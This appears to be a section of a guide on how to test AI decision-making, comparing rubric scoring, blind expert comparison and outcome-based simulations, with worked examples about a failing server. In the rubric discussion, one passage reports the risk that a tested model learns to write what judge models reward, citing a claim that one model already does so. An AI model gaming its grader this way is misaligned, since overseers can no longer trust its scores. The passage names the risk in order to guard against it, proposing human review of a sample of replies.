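Time horizons are easy to overinterpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) also cautions that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. A long time horizon on such tasks doesn't show whether a model can run a project that depends on colleagues changing their minds.

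### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, and a grader decides which criteria a reply meets. HealthBench is the best-known example for language models. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built it from 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge model checks each one separately. The score for a reply is

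(points for all the criteria it meets) / (total of the positive points).

A rubric can reward parts of a decision that a key can't. A criterion can give points for asking about a missing symptom, or for warning the user when to seek help. It can also contain a hidden key. Suppose an engineer who would have switched to the standby writes the rubric for the server question:

| Criterion | Points | Plan to switch | Plan to copy the data |
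|---|---|---|---|
| Moves customers to the standby | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Checks that the standby is up to date | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tells the manager on duty | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes the transaction logs | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **100%** | **10%** |

Both plans are sound, but the engineer wrote the criteria by dividing one plan into pieces. The first two criteria could instead reward a step that limits the harm without endangering the data, and a check of whatever fact that step depends on. If the step is copying the data, the fact might be whether the healthy disk has enough room. With these criteria, both plans would score 100%.

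HealthBench is exposed to this problem because doctors wrote most of its criteria for individual conversations. A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on. This makes one doctor's preference less likely to decide the score, but it leaves out much of what makes each case different.

Adding up points can also hide a disastrous fault, so some faults should fail a reply outright. A model that carries out the whole switching plan and then deletes the logs scores 20% on the engineer's rubric. If the engineer had set the penalty at −3, the model would score 70%, well above the sound plan to copy the data.

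A model can also score high on average without producing acceptable work. Hong and colleagues stress that people would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65%, and that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. Their rubric tests real work, but it also reflects the preferences of one employer. Given examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. Most readers would probably prefer the simple chart, but a criterion about house style would be a poor guide to how another company would judge the same work.

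Using a judge model adds another risk, because the model being tested may learn to write what such judges reward. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra already does this. A person should therefore grade a sample of the replies, including some that read well but recommend something harmful.

### Comparison by experts

An expert can often tell which of two pieces of work is better without a list of criteria. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and an experienced professional's work on each. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of the comparisons.

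The method has no written answer key, so an unexpected approach can win. But graders compare the model's work with that of a professional who took one particular approach, and they may favour that approach if they would have taken it themselves. Suppose the professional switched to the standby and the model copied the data, and both did so equally well. Of the 15 engineers asked for their own first step, nine would switch and four would copy. If each of these 13 prefers the plan they would have chosen, the model wins 31% of the comparisons (4/13), even though 12 of the 15 engineers would accept copying the data.

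Ties help only if graders use them. A tester can ask first whether each piece of work is acceptable, and only then which is better. If two professionals with different approaches did each task, the tester would also see how much a grader's verdict depends on the approach. Human graders agreed with each other on 71% of GDPval's comparisons, so the verdict depends a fair amount on who is grading.

The first question is also needed because a win only means that the model's work was better than one other piece, which may have been poor. When both pieces are excellent, one still loses.

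GDPval's tasks provide much of the framing by giving the model the files and detailed instructions. The model submits its work once and cannot ask questions or respond to a client's comments. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

### Scoring by the outcome

A tester can also measure what a model achieves, ignoring how it works. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. A model starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is what the business is worth at the end. The model has to look for suppliers, notice when a price is too high and change it, so the simulation tests most of the parts of a decision that a keyed question omits.

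Any strategy that makes money earns credit, whether it sells a few expensive drinks or many cheap snacks. The designer's preferences affect the scores through the rules of the simulation and the choice of what to measure. If the simulated customers care only about price, a model that invests in variety will do badly, and the designer has in effect made variety a wrong answer. In a simulated server room, the designer must put a price on a lost order and on a minute without sales, and those prices can determine which first step scores highest. A tester should therefore rerun the scoring with several reasonable prices. If the models' ranking changes, that ranking reflects the designer's aims as well as the models' ability.

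Outcomes can replace an answer key outside simulations too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which models try to invent a way of training AI that works as well as one from a recent human-written paper. Any method counts, and the score is the improvement it produces, so an invention with a different benefit, such as lower cost, might score low. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from the human method.

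METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used the same kind of score for people working with a model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make the script as fast as the others did in eight. Like Bean and colleagues' study, this measures the person and the model together, so it can't show which of them made the good decisions.

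### Good decisions and lucky results

A single outcome is a poor measure of a decision, because a bad choice sometimes turns out well. Suppose the two possible steps have these costs:

| Step | Usual result | Other result | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the standby | £1,000 (95%) | £20,000 (5%) | £1,950 |
| Keep restarting the server | £50,000 (70%) | £0 (30%) | £35,000 |

In a single run, there is a 30% chance that the model that keeps restarting the server beats the model that switches. If each model's score is its average over five independent runs, the chance falls to about 1 in 400.

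Human graders also make the mistake of judging decisions by their outcomes. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical and gambling decisions to people, along with everything the decision-maker had known. People rated the same decision as better when told it had turned out well. A tester who wants experts to judge a model's decision should therefore show them the information the model had at the time and hide the outcome.

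Repeated runs don't fully solve the problem when the bad result is rare. If a plan has a 2% chance of destroying the company's data each time it is run, there is still a 67% chance that 20 runs will cause no damage (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). METR estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible to pass, every model would appear to fall short of 99% even on the shortest ones.

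When disasters are rare, the tester has to examine the decision itself as well as its results. In the server example, the tester would check whether the model confirmed that the standby was up to date before switching, even in runs where the standby was up to date. A rubric can score this if it gives credit for the check however the model makes it.

The variation between runs also matters, because an owner who can afford only one business would want to know the worst result as well as the average. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,218 on average over five runs, but in its worst run it ended with $476, less than it started with.

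### Matching a claim to a format

A tester who wants to make a claim about decision-making can work backwards from it:

1. Write down the claim, including who acts on the model's answer and what would count as a good result.
2. Go through the five parts of a decision and mark the ones that the real job leaves to the model.
3. Choose the cheapest format that leaves the same parts to the model.
4. Before testing any models, score two sound plans that differ and one bad plan. If the sound plans get very different scores, look for the author's preference in the key, the rubric, the comparison work or the simulator.
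5. If a cheaper format is to stand in for the real job, show that it predicts results for models that played no part in setting it up, including the strongest ones.
6. If that evidence is missing, narrow the claim to what the test made the model do.

| Claim about the model | Format that could support it |
|---|---|
| It can tell sound steps from unsound ones | Select-all questions, or a yes or no on each option |
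| It finds every infected computer | An open question that requires the complete list |
| It can think of a workable step from the facts given | An open question that accepts any sound answer |
| It notices missing facts and asks for them | A conversation that withholds facts, scored with a rubric |
| It produces work that a client would accept | Real tasks, with experts judging acceptability before preference |
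| It gets good results over weeks | A simulation with many runs and several ways of valuing the outcome |
| It helps people decide better | A randomised trial that compares people with and without it |

The company wants to leave the model in charge overnight, but the 95% score supports only the first of these claims, and only partly, because a model can choose one sound step without judging the other five. The company would need the simulation, including some runs in which the standby is out of date and nobody mentions it.
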